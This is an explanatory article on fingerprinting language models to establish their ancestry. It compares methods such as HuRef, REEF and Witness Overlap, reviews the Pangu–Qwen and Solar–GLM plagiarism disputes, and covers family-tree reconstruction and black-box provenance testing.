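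Zhang and Goldstein handle disguises differently and still calculate a p-value. They start with the embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens that both models use identify which rows correspond, even if the models have different vocabularies or widths. The method finds the rotation that best maps one table onto the other, then the column reordering closest to that rotation. If t measures their agreement and d is the number of columns:

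p = d! × exp(−t²/2)

With 4,096 columns, t can reach 4,096, and the p-value becomes tiny once t is much above 245. The embeddings alone are usually enough to tell whether two models are related when nobody has tried to hide the relationship. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method could miss some combinations of ways of disguising it.

### What other fingerprints measure

Most fingerprints give a similarity score, and the user has to choose a cutoff. They differ in what they measure:

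- HuRef (2024) multiplies weight matrices in such a way that reordering cancels out. In an attention layer, for instance, a disguise P changes the query and key matrices to W_Q P and W_K P, but W_Q P(W_K P)ᵀ is still W_Q W_Kᵀ. The method also uses the embeddings of rare tokens, which cancels reordering elsewhere in the model.
- REEF (2025) runs about 200 questions through both models and records the internal activity in one layer. It makes a table for each model of how similar its activity is for each pair of questions, then compares the two tables with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). The models can have different widths.
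- AttnDiff, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, uses pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". It records how the change shifts each model's attention and summarizes the shift by its largest singular values.
- Spectral methods use the singular values of the weight matrices themselves, which reordering does not affect. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, measure how evenly the singular values of G are spread in each layer, and reduce the whole model to eight numbers.
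- TrFP, from Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measures how strongly each layer changes the model's internal activity.

Tang and colleagues ran the widest recent comparison. The first five score columns in the table compare related models, so their scores should be high, while those in the last column should be low. The merge column gives the lowest score between a merge and any of its three parents.

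| Fingerprint | Llama 2 and Llemma | Llama 2 and pruned 1.3B version | OLMo 2 and GPTQ copy | Merge and parents | Qwen2.5 and reordered copy | Average for unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.51 | 0.02 | not possible | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| HuRef | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| REEF | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| AttnDiff | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
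| TrFP | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

### Pruning, quantization, merging and added layers

Merging interferes least with these tests, because a merge keeps its parents' shared unit order and stays close to each of them. Heavy further training and pruning interfere more with weight-based fingerprints. HuRef misses Llemma, which the matching test easily detected, perhaps because multiplying several altered matrices compounds the changes. The direct score of 0.51 is far above the 0.03 typical of unrelated models, though it looks inconclusive by itself.

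The type of pruning matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that HuRef scored about 0.95 when pruning only set individual weights to zero, but between 0.35 and 0.61 when pruning removed whole units and layers. REEF can also fail under heavy pruning. In Liu, Ning and colleagues' *FNF* (2026), it scored 0.28 for Llama 2 Chat with half its weights removed by one method, and 0.001 for Vicuna pruned the same way.

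Quantization usually lowers similarity scores only slightly. HuRef's score of 0.01 for OLMo 2 is an exception, since HuRef scored 0.98 or higher for two other GPTQ models. The spectral fingerprint of He and colleagues scored 0.93 for a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 and 0.91 for an 8-bit copy.

A developer can also stretch a model by adding layers and training it further. Solar 10.7B has 48 layers and came from Mistral 7B, which has 32. Liu and colleagues found that REEF scored only 0.32 for this pair but 0.99 for another stretched copy of Mistral. Their own method, which looks for groups of units that are active together, scored 0.57 and 0.58. Removing layers can be less disruptive. For a copy of Mistral that had lost 6 of its 32 layers, He and colleagues got a score of 0.92.

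Different teams can get different scores from the same test on the same models. When HuRef was used to compare Llama 2 with Llemma, Tang and colleagues got 0.02, while Zhang and colleagues got 0.51. With REEF on one pruned Llama, the two teams got 0.57 and 0.97. One team's published score is therefore a poor guide to the cutoff another team should use.

### Deliberate disguise

Reordering the weights defeats only the direct comparison, but Zhu and colleagues describe other changes that defeat HuRef and leave a model's output intact. An attacker can also target the fingerprint itself. In a Qwen model, He and colleagues altered the strongest components of G by 2%, which lowered the model's similarity to the original to 0.65 but raised its prediction error by 12%. A more careful attack lowered the similarity to 0.89, just below the cutoff of 0.9 that they used elsewhere, and raised the error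 by only 3%.

An advantage of methods that run prompts through the model is that the examiner can keep the prompts secret. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to evade AttnDiff on 12 leaked prompt pairs. The model's score fell from 0.99 to 0.74 on those pairs but stayed at 0.99 on new ones. Tang and colleagues got a similar result for TrFP, whose score stayed above 0.5 on private prompts even when the attacker knew exactly how the method worked. Secrecy is a drawback in a public dispute, because outsiders can't repeat a test without the prompts.

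### False accusations

*Stemma*, a 2026 paper on black-box tests, warns that false claims about a model's origin can have serious legal and reputational consequences. It therefore reports the share of related pairs each method detects when it wrongly labels only 1% of unrelated pairs as related. At that error rate, on the LeaFBench benchmark, REEF detected 63% of related pairs, HuRef 94%, and Zhang and Goldstein's method all of them.

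REEF can give unrelated models very high scores. Tang and colleagues tested 672 unrelated pairs, and all of them scored above the usual cutoff of 0.5. This is partly a statistical problem. With 200 questions and 8,192 units, random noise scores 0.976, because random activity makes each question look almost equally different from all the others in both models. A corrected formula lowers this to 0.001. But with the correction, seven independently trained models scored between 0.61 and 0.80, compared with an average of 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights. Training evidently leads separate models to represent text in similar ways, and correcting the formula will not remove that similarity.

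Tests of AttnDiff have given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues report scores below 0.22 for unrelated architectures, but their precision figures imply that 8 of 33 unrelated models scored above 0.25. Tang and colleagues found an average score of 0.75. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a cutoff of 0.9 produced no false positives but missed 8 of 36 related models.

Weight statistics can also mislead. One method compares how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer, and its inventors used it to accuse Huawei's Pangu model of copying. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) applied it to 27 pairs of independent models, and six pairs scored above 0.9, including Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B at 0.956. Scores that high were therefore not evidence of copying, though a much stricter cutoff would have separated these pairs from models with a shared base, which scored at least 0.997.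 Under HuRef, 26 of the independent pairs scored below 0.1, but Llama 2 and DeepSeek scored 0.38, higher than the pruned Llama in Tang and colleagues' table.

Small test sets can hide such errors. The fingerprint from He et al. perfectly separated related from unrelated models in a set of 29 pairs, but in a larger set of 120 it wrongly linked 4 of 90 unrelated pairs and found 27 of 30 related ones. TrFP made no errors on 672 unrelated pairs, but these came from only seven model families, so they amount to far fewer than 672 independent trials.

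Some apparent errors are disagreements over what "related" means. Liu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B as related because they belong to the same series. FuseLLM has the weights of Llama 2 and learned the behavior of two other models, and Zhang and colleagues count it as a success that AttnDiff linked FuseLLM to those two. Zhu and colleagues don't count two models as related just because one was trained on the other's behavior. An accusation of copied weights needs a test of the weights, with a baseline from models known to be independent.

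The law office is in a good position to run such a test. Averaging and quantization leave hidden units in place, so the matching test should link the office's file to Tamarack with an extremely small p-value. But it should also link the file to Tamarack-Law and to other fine-tunes of Tamarack that weren't part of the merge, so finding the actual parents takes a different kind of comparison.

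## Two public disputes over ancestry

In two recent disputes, people publicly accused a company of building on another company's weights because a similarity score looked too high to be a coincidence. Both accused companies said they had trained their models from scratch, meaning from random initial weights.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which argued that Huawei had "upcycled" the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means building a mixture of experts from an ordinary model's weights and then training it further.

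Their fingerprint uses the four main weight matrices in each attention layer: query, key, value and output. They computed the standard deviation of each matrix's weights. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so this reduces its attention weights to four lists of 48 numbers. They rescaled each list to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then computed the correlation between matching lists from the two models. Reordering a model's hidden units does not change these numbers, so it would not hide the model's ancestry from this test.

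The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927.

As a baseline, the paper reported correlations among twelve models, most of them between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also checked known derivatives, including fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose curves nearly coincided with their parents'. The most relevant control was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which its developers had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. It kept a similar pattern, but it was only one example. By contrast, *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) tested a later weight-based fingerprint on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models.

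In the baseline, correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, although models of different sizes usually start from separate random weights. A shared design and training method may therefore be enough to produce a high score. Neighboring layers also tend to have similar values. Two lists that both rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly whatever caused the rise, so 48 layers provide much less evidence than 48 independent measurements would.

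Chen, Shang and Liu later tested this fingerprint and included some of the missing controls. The table combines their results with those of Yoon and colleagues.

| Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Most pairs among the original twelve models | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pairs within the Qwen family | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 |
| Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B (independent) | 0.956 |
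| Pairs with a shared base, in the later test | at least 0.997 |

Pangu's score is within the range found for independent models and lower than that of any pair with a shared base. This doesn't clear Huawei, because long further training could lower the score of a true derivative. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, far more than an ordinary fine-tune uses.

HonestAGI also reported that the spread of the feed-forward weights was similar in Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B but differed between Qwen2.5-14B and an older Qwen mixture-of-experts model. An update on the project's page, *LLM Fingerprint*, reported close matches in the attention layers' bias terms, which are constants added to the results of the matrix multiplications. These comparisons make the resemblance harder to dismiss, but they need baselines too. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also have different tokenizers. Yoon and colleagues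 guessed that Huawei might have given the unmatched tokens new random embeddings, which is possible, but they had no evidence for it.

A property that depends on the random initial weights would be more informative. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that an untrained model can strongly favor one token, and that which token depends on the random seed. A fingerprint based on such a property could distinguish models that have the same design but different initial weights.

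Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the lab acknowledged using some open-source code from other language models and said it had marked the copyright notices. Someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, but this does not mean the analysis was retracted.

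The question of ancestry remains open. Developers in some other disputes have later admitted using an undisclosed base model, but Huawei has not, and it does not appear to have published training logs or early checkpoints (weights saved partway through training). Outsiders could still run a formal independence test, since both models' weights are public. HonestAGI also accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report and suggested that the model's main contributors probably knew, though even proof of shared weights would not show what each contributor knew.

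### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

The second dispute lasted three days. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean startup Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B, from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from the Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. His main evidence was that certain normalization weights in the two models had a cosine similarity of 96.8%.

Upstage was one of five teams in a government program to build Korean base models, and the government was about to eliminate one team. The science ministry's criteria for a model trained from scratch included random initial weights and a traceable training history, according to KoreaTechDesk, so a model built on GLM's weights would not have qualified.

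Normalization keeps a model's internal activity within a stable range. The model rescales the activity, then multiplies each component by a learned normalization weight. Developers usually set all these weights to 1 at the start of training, even when every large matrix starts with random values. Two independent models can therefore begin with identical normalization weights, and training often leaves them positive and fairly close together.

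Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose two models have these normalization weights:

a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9)

b = (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9)

Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 1.21 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 4.00. Each list has a squared length of 4.04, so the cosine is 4.00 / 4.04, or about 0.99.

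Correlation uses the same formula but first subtracts each list's mean, which is 1 here. That leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The products are 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0, so the correlation is 0. You can't use which weights are above average in one model to predict which are above average in the other. The cosine was high only because all the weights were near 1.

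More generally, if two lists have the same mean m, the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r, then:

cos(a, b) = (m² + r s²) / (m² + s²)

If two lists each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their cosine can't fall below 0.98, even if they vary in exactly opposite ways. Two uncorrelated lists have a cosine of about 0.968 if each list's standard deviation is about 18% of its mean.

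### The accuser's re-analysis

Sionic AI later published a correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which gives the earlier cosine as 0.99 instead of 96.8%. It explains that the shared mean had inflated the score and that even 0.99 means little unless it is compared with the scores of other model pairs.

The new analysis used correlation and added two controls. INTELLECT-3, a known derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, had a correlation of about 1.0 with its parent. Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, gave about 0.02. The correlation between Solar and GLM was about 0.01.

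Each normalization layer in Solar has 4,096 weights. Correlations between unrelated lists of that length typically fall within about 0.03 of zero, so Solar's result looks like that of an unrelated model. The original analysis needed both the derivative, to show that the test can detect a relationship, and the unrelated model, to show what result to expect when there is none.

This result makes it very unlikely that the model is an ordinary fine-tune of GLM, but someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could reset the normalization weights and retrain them. Sionic AI therefore warned that these weights alone can't settle a model's ancestry.

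### What Upstage's records added

On January 2, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while about 2,000 others watched online, according to Digital Today. The records showed the prediction error starting high and gradually falling, as expected for a model that starts with random weights.

Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), dated three days later, compares Solar's scores during training with those of GLM-4.5-Base. Solar took about 11 trillion tokens to match GLM in English and 17.8 trillion in Korean. A model that started from GLM's weights would probably have scored well much earlier.

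Such records come from the accused company, so they are only as reliable as its account of them. Checkpoints are stronger evidence than a graph because outsiders can test whether an early checkpoint is related to the finished model and unrelated to GLM, and whether later checkpoints follow plausibly from earlier ones.

Some of Upstage's other arguments were weaker. Kim said the disputed weights made up about 0.0004% of the model, which is about right: two sets of 4,096 normalization weights in each of 48 layers come to 393,216 out of 102.6 billion. But he also concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different, which doesn't follow, because the comparison never examined those weights. KoreaTechDesk turned the figure into a claim that only 0.0004% of Solar's weights matched GLM's.

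Kim also said the models shared only about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar's vocabulary, whereas related tokenizers usually overlap by more than 70%. The percentage depends on which model's vocabulary is used as the base, and the same 80,000 tokens are about 53% of GLM's smaller one. A different tokenizer is some evidence of separate development, but a developer can replace a tokenizer and keep most of the other weights, as HonestAGI suspected in the Pangu case.

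A model that starts from random weights can still be trained with help from other models. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens of training data with its own Solar Pro 2 and other open models. It also used answers from GLM-4.5-Air and other models to train a classifier that rated the difficulty of questions for Solar's training data. GLM therefore had some influence on Solar's training, but this is not evidence that Solar inherited GLM's weights.

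### Shared code and shared designs

The dispute also involved Solar's code. A Hugging Face user noted in *关于Solar-Open-100B模型源码注释引用来源的疑问* (a question about the source credited in Solar's code) that one file credited an ordinary GLM-4 model but closely resembled the code for GLM's mixture-of-experts version. Upstage told Digital Today that it had reused parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase to make Solar easier to run, as the Apache 2.0 license allows, and had corrected the wording of the credit.

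This code tells a computer how to run the model and contains none of the trained weights. The code for two models can be nearly identical or different whether or not the models are related. A missing credit for the code may be a licensing problem, but it isn't evidence of copied weights.

The same applies to the design. Upstage reports choosing an arrangement close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 8 of 128 experts active for each token plus one that is always active. Anyone can copy those numbers from a published description and train a model from scratch.

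### The apology and the cost

Ko apologized on January 3. He said he had gone public before checking further because the model was a matter of national discussion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. National importance is a good reason to investigate quickly, but it also makes a mistake more damaging. The controls in the re-analysis would have taken little computation, because normalization weights are a very small part of each model.

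Upstage had to defend itself within a day, just before an evaluation that could have removed it from the program and while it was preparing to go public. The ministry planned another check of the model despite the presentation. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, reported that the episode had started a wider debate about whether the country should keep funding its own base models.

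Upstage could answer quickly because it had kept its training records and could draw an audience. A hobbyist who was just as wrongly accused might have neither.

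## Finding the parent and rebuilding the family tree

The law office can use the matching test to find out which family its file belongs to. To identify the parents, the office also has to know which model descends from which, and it can't learn that from a similarity score alone.

### Why similarity has no direction

The distance between two models' weights is the same in both directions. In the earlier example, one weight is 0.50 in Tamarack and 0.60 in Tamarack-Law, so the gap is 0.10 whichever model came first. Correlations and cosines are symmetric too.

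Distances among three models can show which are directly linked. Suppose a parent, P, has two children, A and B, and that their weight changes each have length 1 and are perpendicular, as changes from separate training runs nearly are. P is then at distance 1 from each child, while the children are √2, or about 1.41, apart. Linking the closest models gives the path A–P–B, with no direct link between the siblings. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) found that weight distance recovered every link in their 25 test trees, ignoring direction. The method they propose needs only output probabilities.

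The path A–P–B fits three histories. P may be the parent of both A and B, A may be the parent of P and the grandparent of B, or B may be the parent of P and the grandparent of A. A tree of n models without arrows fits n histories, one for each model that could be the root. Choosing the root fixes the direction of every arrow, but the distances between models don't show which one is the root.

### MoTHer

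Horwitz and colleagues look for the direction in the distribution of each model's weights. Their method, MoTHer (for Model Tree Heritage Recovery), has four steps:

1. Cluster the models into families by the distances between their weights. The user supplies the number of families.
2. Measure the distance between every two models in a family. For full fine-tunes, this is the ordinary distance between weight matrices, averaged over layers. For LoRA fine-tunes, it is the highest rank of the difference in any layer.
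3. Compute the kurtosis of each model's weights, a measure of how extreme the outliers are.
4. Give every possible arrow a cost and find the tree with the lowest total.

For a matrix whose weights w have mean μ, with E standing for an average over the matrix:

kurtosis = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises almost steadily during training on broad data and falls during training on a narrow task. A fine-tune should therefore have lower kurtosis than its parent. Each arrow's weight is the distance between its two models, plus a penalty if it runs from lower kurtosis to higher. If P has the highest kurtosis in the example and the penalty is 0.3, the tree with arrows from P to both children has a total weight of 2.0. The chain from A through P to B has a total weight of 2.3. The method chooses the tree with the lower total, so it correctly makes P the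 root.

MoTHer did well on vision models that the researchers had trained themselves and whose family trees they knew. It got 94% of the parent-child links and their directions right among full fine-tunes, and all of them among LoRA fine-tunes of varying rank. In a deeper tree of 121 models, accuracy was 79%. Quantizing half the models to 16 or 8 bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

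Kurtosis is the weak step because it moves in opposite directions in broad and narrow training. The user has to know which kind each model had, and an auditor with no record of the training would have to guess. Stable Diffusion's early versions were each trained further on general data, so Horwitz and colleagues reversed the rule for them, and MoTHer then got three of the four links right.

Real model families are much harder to reconstruct. When Horwitz and colleagues built their atlas, they tested MoTHer on three families from Hugging Face and replaced it with a method that also uses facts about the hub.

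| Family | Links correct with MoTHer | Links correct with the atlas method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 51% | 85% |

The atlas method assumes that parents are uploaded before their children, which held for 99.7% of the declared links. It also assumes that exact duplicates and quantized copies have no children, which held for 99.4% of quantized copies. Without the rule for quantized copies, accuracy on the Llama family fell to 37%, because a quantized copy is almost as close to its parent's other children as the parent is.

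Another rule uses upload times to separate two patterns that look alike by weight distance. Checkpoints saved during one training run form a chain, while variants trained with different settings all share one parent. If the models closest in weights are also closest in upload time, the method treats them as a chain.

Upload dates help to map a hub but are weaker evidence in a dispute, because they show when someone published a model, not when someone trained it. A re-upload of a deleted parent will also be newer than the parent's children.

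### Neural Lineage and Neural Phylogeny

Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, avoid the question of direction by assuming that the child is known. The task is to choose its parent from a list of candidates. One version of the method uses the fact that fine-tuning changes weights only slightly. It predicts the child's output on an input x from the candidate's output and its gradient, the table of how strongly each output responds to each weight:

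predicted output = candidate's output + gradient × (child's weights − candidate's weights)

For the true parent, this prediction should be close to the child's actual output. The second version trains a separate network to recognize parents. In one demonstration on 300 vision models, it identified every parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. In another, it found the source of each layer in a model that Yu and Wang had assembled from several others and then fine-tuned. That would be useful for merges that stack layers instead of averaging them. Besides the weights, the first version needs suitable inputs to run through the models, and the second needs families with known ancestry to train on.

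Neural Phylogeny, Yu and Wang's 2025 follow-up, looks for related pairs in a mixed collection of models and infers which model in each pair is the parent. Its simplest rule picks the one with the smaller overall weight norm. It also uses trained detectors.

### Witness Overlap

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) predicts which of two models is the parent by using a third member of the family, called a witness. From each candidate, the method measures the angle between the direction to the other candidate and the direction to the witness. The candidate with the wider angle (lower cosine) is the predicted parent.

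If the two changes are perpendicular and each has length 1, we can plot P at (0, 0), A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1). Suppose we use B as the witness to decide whether P or A is the parent.

- From P, the direction to A is (1, 0) and the direction to B is (0, 1). Their cosine is 0.
- From A, the direction to P is (−1, 0) and the direction to B is (−1, 1). Their cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

P has the lower cosine, so P is the parent. The directions from A to the other two models partly overlap, because reaching either model means undoing A's training.

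Real changes are neither exactly perpendicular nor equal in size. Let ρ be the cosine between the two children's weight changes, and let λ be the length of A's change divided by the length of the witness's. Then:

cosine at P = ρ

cosine at A = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

The rule gives the right answer when ρ < λ/2 and the wrong one when ρ > λ/2. It can fail if the children changed in similar ways or if A changed much less than the witness. For example, if A's change is a tenth as long as the witness's and ρ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.1 at P and 0 at A, so the rule incorrectly identifies A as the parent.

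The rule amounts to choosing whichever candidate is closer to the witness, because the wider angle in any triangle is opposite the longer side. The actual method computes a cosine for each weight matrix and averages them, which keeps a few heavily changed matrices from determining the result. A second version compares only the 16 strongest directions in each matrix's change, found by singular value decomposition.

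Li and colleagues tested both versions on 176 language models in 16 families, each made up of one base model and its declared children. The table compares both versions with the earlier methods, using a single witness to orient each link. For Neural Phylogeny, they used only the norm rule, because the trained detectors need labeled families.

| Method | Parent–child links oriented correctly | Base models identified |
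|---|---|---|
| Witness Overlap, cosine | 95.3% | 15 of 16 |
| Witness Overlap, strongest directions | 93.5% | 16 of 16 |
| Smallest average distance to the family | not tested | 13 of 16 |
| Neural Phylogeny, norm rule | 76.9% | 3 of 16 |
| MoTHer | 74.4% | 3 of 16 |

The two older rules orient links better than guessing, which would get half of them right. They are poor at finding the base model because a single child with an unusual norm or kurtosis can be mistaken for it. Averaging over every available witness raised the cosine version's accuracy to 99.4%.

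The cosine version failed in 73 of 1,542 comparisons. In several of these, the child had barely changed, while the witnesses' changes were tens of thousands of times as large. Pruning can also break the method. When Li and colleagues set the smallest 30% of weights to zero in every child of GPT-2, the cosine version got the direction of only 18% of links right, far worse than guessing. Pruning probably removes many of the same small weights from every child, which makes their changes point in similar directions.

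### Siblings, chains and the choice of witness

The same scores can help tell a parent and child from two siblings. In the ideal case, a parent–child pair gives cosines of 0 and 0.71, while two siblings with a third sibling as witness give 0.5 at both ends. Li and colleagues therefore used the lower of the two scores, which had an AUC of 0.898. With a cutoff chosen on other families, average accuracy over the two kinds of pair was 82.4%. This is high enough to help narrow a search but too low to establish who built on whose work.

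Li and colleagues also trained five chains of models, fine-tuning each chain first on general knowledge questions, then on conversations, then on medical questions. Given the base model, the method put all five chains in the right order. Random guessing would do this about once in 7,800 attempts, since the three models in each chain have six possible orders. But sorting the models by distance from the base should also work when successive changes are nearly perpendicular, and they do not report that comparison.

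The base has to be known because Witness Overlap does not fully solve the problem of the path A–P–B. If A is the parent of P and P is the parent of B, the three models can form the same triangle as before, and the method will still name P as the root, although A came first. More generally, a witness that descends from the child is closer to the child than to the parent, so the method mistakes the child for the parent. The high scores therefore depend partly on the test families, in which nearly every possible witness is a sibling of the child. Li and colleagues say they have not validated the method on complex family trees.

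### Model cards as the answer key

Researchers need to know the models' true ancestry to score any of these methods. Li and colleagues took it from Hugging Face model cards and repository descriptions. The atlas team started from the `base_model` entry, then checked the 800 largest groups by hand and filled in missing values. Both sets of ancestry records can therefore contain uploaders' errors.

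Such errors may be common. In their work on MoTHer, Horwitz and colleagues read 500 randomly chosen cards and estimated that fewer than half of those with any useful ancestry information named the actual parent. Many named only the root.

Some of Witness Overlap's recorded failures look like errors in the lineage labels. OpenThinker-Agent-v1 and OpenThinker-Agent-v1-SFT are both labelled as direct children of Qwen3-8B, but their weight changes have a cosine similarity of 0.9985, and their names suggest that one was trained from the other. If so, the method failed because the family was not the simple star given in the labels, in which every model is a direct child of the base. Three preference-trained versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, from different accounts, have weight changes with cosine similarities of at least 0.9999. They may be near-copies of one another, or three people may have run the same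 tutorial.

Label errors don't explain MoTHer's poor results on real families, since the atlas method scored far higher against the same labels. But they do make high scores less reliable, because a method that matches the model cards perfectly also reproduces their mistakes.

Researchers can avoid the problem by training their own model families, as Horwitz and colleagues did for MoTHer, but such families are tidier than real ones. Bin Adil and Aamir used real, independently documented models, but only 15 of them, which is a small test set.

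### Missing models and the cost of a whole hub

A tree-building method has to assign every model except the root a parent from the collection, even if the real parent is gone. In their atlas, Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of 33,870 parent models no longer existed on the hub. One of them, the original repository of Stable Diffusion 1.5, left 3,038 broken references.

If a deleted model had one child, the method will probably attach that child to its grandparent, which is at least a true ancestor. With two children, the result can be worse. Suppose the deleted model and both its children each differ from their own parent by the same amount, in perpendicular directions. Each child is then √2 times that amount from both the grandparent and its sibling, so distance alone doesn't favor the grandparent. If the deleted model had changed more than its children did, the siblings would be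 closer to each other than to the grandparent, and the method could record one as the parent of the other.

Comparing every model with every other also takes a lot of computation. The hub's 2.75 million models form almost 3.8 trillion pairs, though differences in architecture rule out most of them. The atlas method reduces the work by comparing only 100 randomly chosen neurons per model, with little loss of accuracy. Witness Overlap needs sets of three models, and a family of 1,000 has about 500 million combinations of one candidate root and two other members. Li and colleagues' test on 176 models took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

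Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples a model with 7 billion weights in about two minutes by reading only 100 to 300 MB of its roughly 15 GB. At that rate, one computer would need roughly ten years to sample the whole hub, but a hundred could do it in about five weeks.

### Naming the parents of a merge

Neither MoTHer's tree nor Witness Overlap can represent a model with two parents. Li and colleagues tested merges of two siblings, and with one witness the method placed about 96% of them below the shared base, but it doesn't identify which models were merged.

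A merged model's parents are easy to find when they are unrelated. In a small experiment, Horwitz and colleagues averaged pairs of independent vision models, fine-tuned the results, and correctly identified both parents every time. The fine-tuned models had a cosine similarity of between 0.19 and 0.98 with their parents' families, and almost exactly zero with the family that wasn't used.

Most merges on a hub combine related models, which makes similarity much less informative. Zhang and colleagues compared the weights of EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of three language models, with those of each parent and got cosine similarities of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989. These numbers confirm that the models are related but do not show how much each parent contributed, and a sibling that had no part in the merge could score nearly as high.

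To find the proportions, Bin Adil and Aamir subtract the shared base model first. What remains of the merge should be a weighted sum of the candidates' weight changes:

merge − base = α₁ΔW₁ + α₂ΔW₂ + …

The base model receives the remaining share, so the shares add up to one. In Tamarack-Counsel, the earlier weight changed by +0.03, compared with +0.10 in Tamarack-Law and −0.04 in Tamarack-Chat. Many pairs of shares would produce that change. Suppose a second weight changed by +0.04 in Tamarack-Counsel, +0.02 in Tamarack-Law and +0.06 in Tamarack-Chat. Only shares of 0.5 and 0.5 fit both weights. The tool fits about 500,000 sampled weights together to find the shares with the smallest error.

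An extra candidate nearly always improves the fit a little, even if it had nothing to do with the merge. The tool therefore reports a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single candidate. For NeuralPipe-7B, a merge with a published recipe, the mixture removed 78%. For Monarch-7B, it removed only 22%, so the tool labeled the result ambiguous, even though its estimated shares were nearly right. Two of Monarch's parents had almost the same weight change, and the random deletions in DARE, the merge method, added noise.

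The list of candidates also has to be complete. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B, and the tool gave Monarch a share of 1.000 when the list included it. When the list included earlier ancestors but not Monarch, the tool gave one of them a share of 0.44. The 0.44 reflected inherited weights and did not appear in any recipe.

The law office could run this analysis on its 4-bit file, because the tool reads GGUF and rounding errors should largely average out over so many weights. If the office could list Tamarack, Tamarack-Law and Tamarack-Chat as candidates, it should find shares near 0, 0.5 and 0.5. But the anonymous user has deleted Tamarack-Chat. With only the other two, the fit would assign about half to Tamarack-Law and half to Tamarack, and leave a large error. That error could come from a missing parent, later training or quantization, and the fit alone would not show which.

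## Tracing ancestry without access to the weights

The law office could examine its model because it had the file. Suppose the legal publisher suspects that another company's online legal assistant runs on Tamarack-Law. The publisher can send questions and read the answers, but it can't compare weights because they stay on the other company's servers. Sometimes a leaked model name or a distinctive tokenizer reveals the underlying model. Otherwise the publisher has to look for evidence of ancestry in the text the assistant writes or, if the service provides them, in the probabilities the model assigns to tokens.

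### Comparing next tokens

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and its claimed parent the same short, unfinished sentences and count how often both choose the same next token. They avoid famous phrases, which nearly every model would finish the same way. If a service picks its tokens partly at random, the tester can repeat each prompt and take the most frequent next token.

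The tester also measures a baseline, which is how often the suspect agrees with several control models known not to be its ancestors. Suppose the suspect agrees with the claimed parent on 45% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 38%. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur with a probability of about 0.0007. If the control's rate were 42% instead, the p-value would be about 0.09 with 1,000 prompts and about 0.01 with 3,000.

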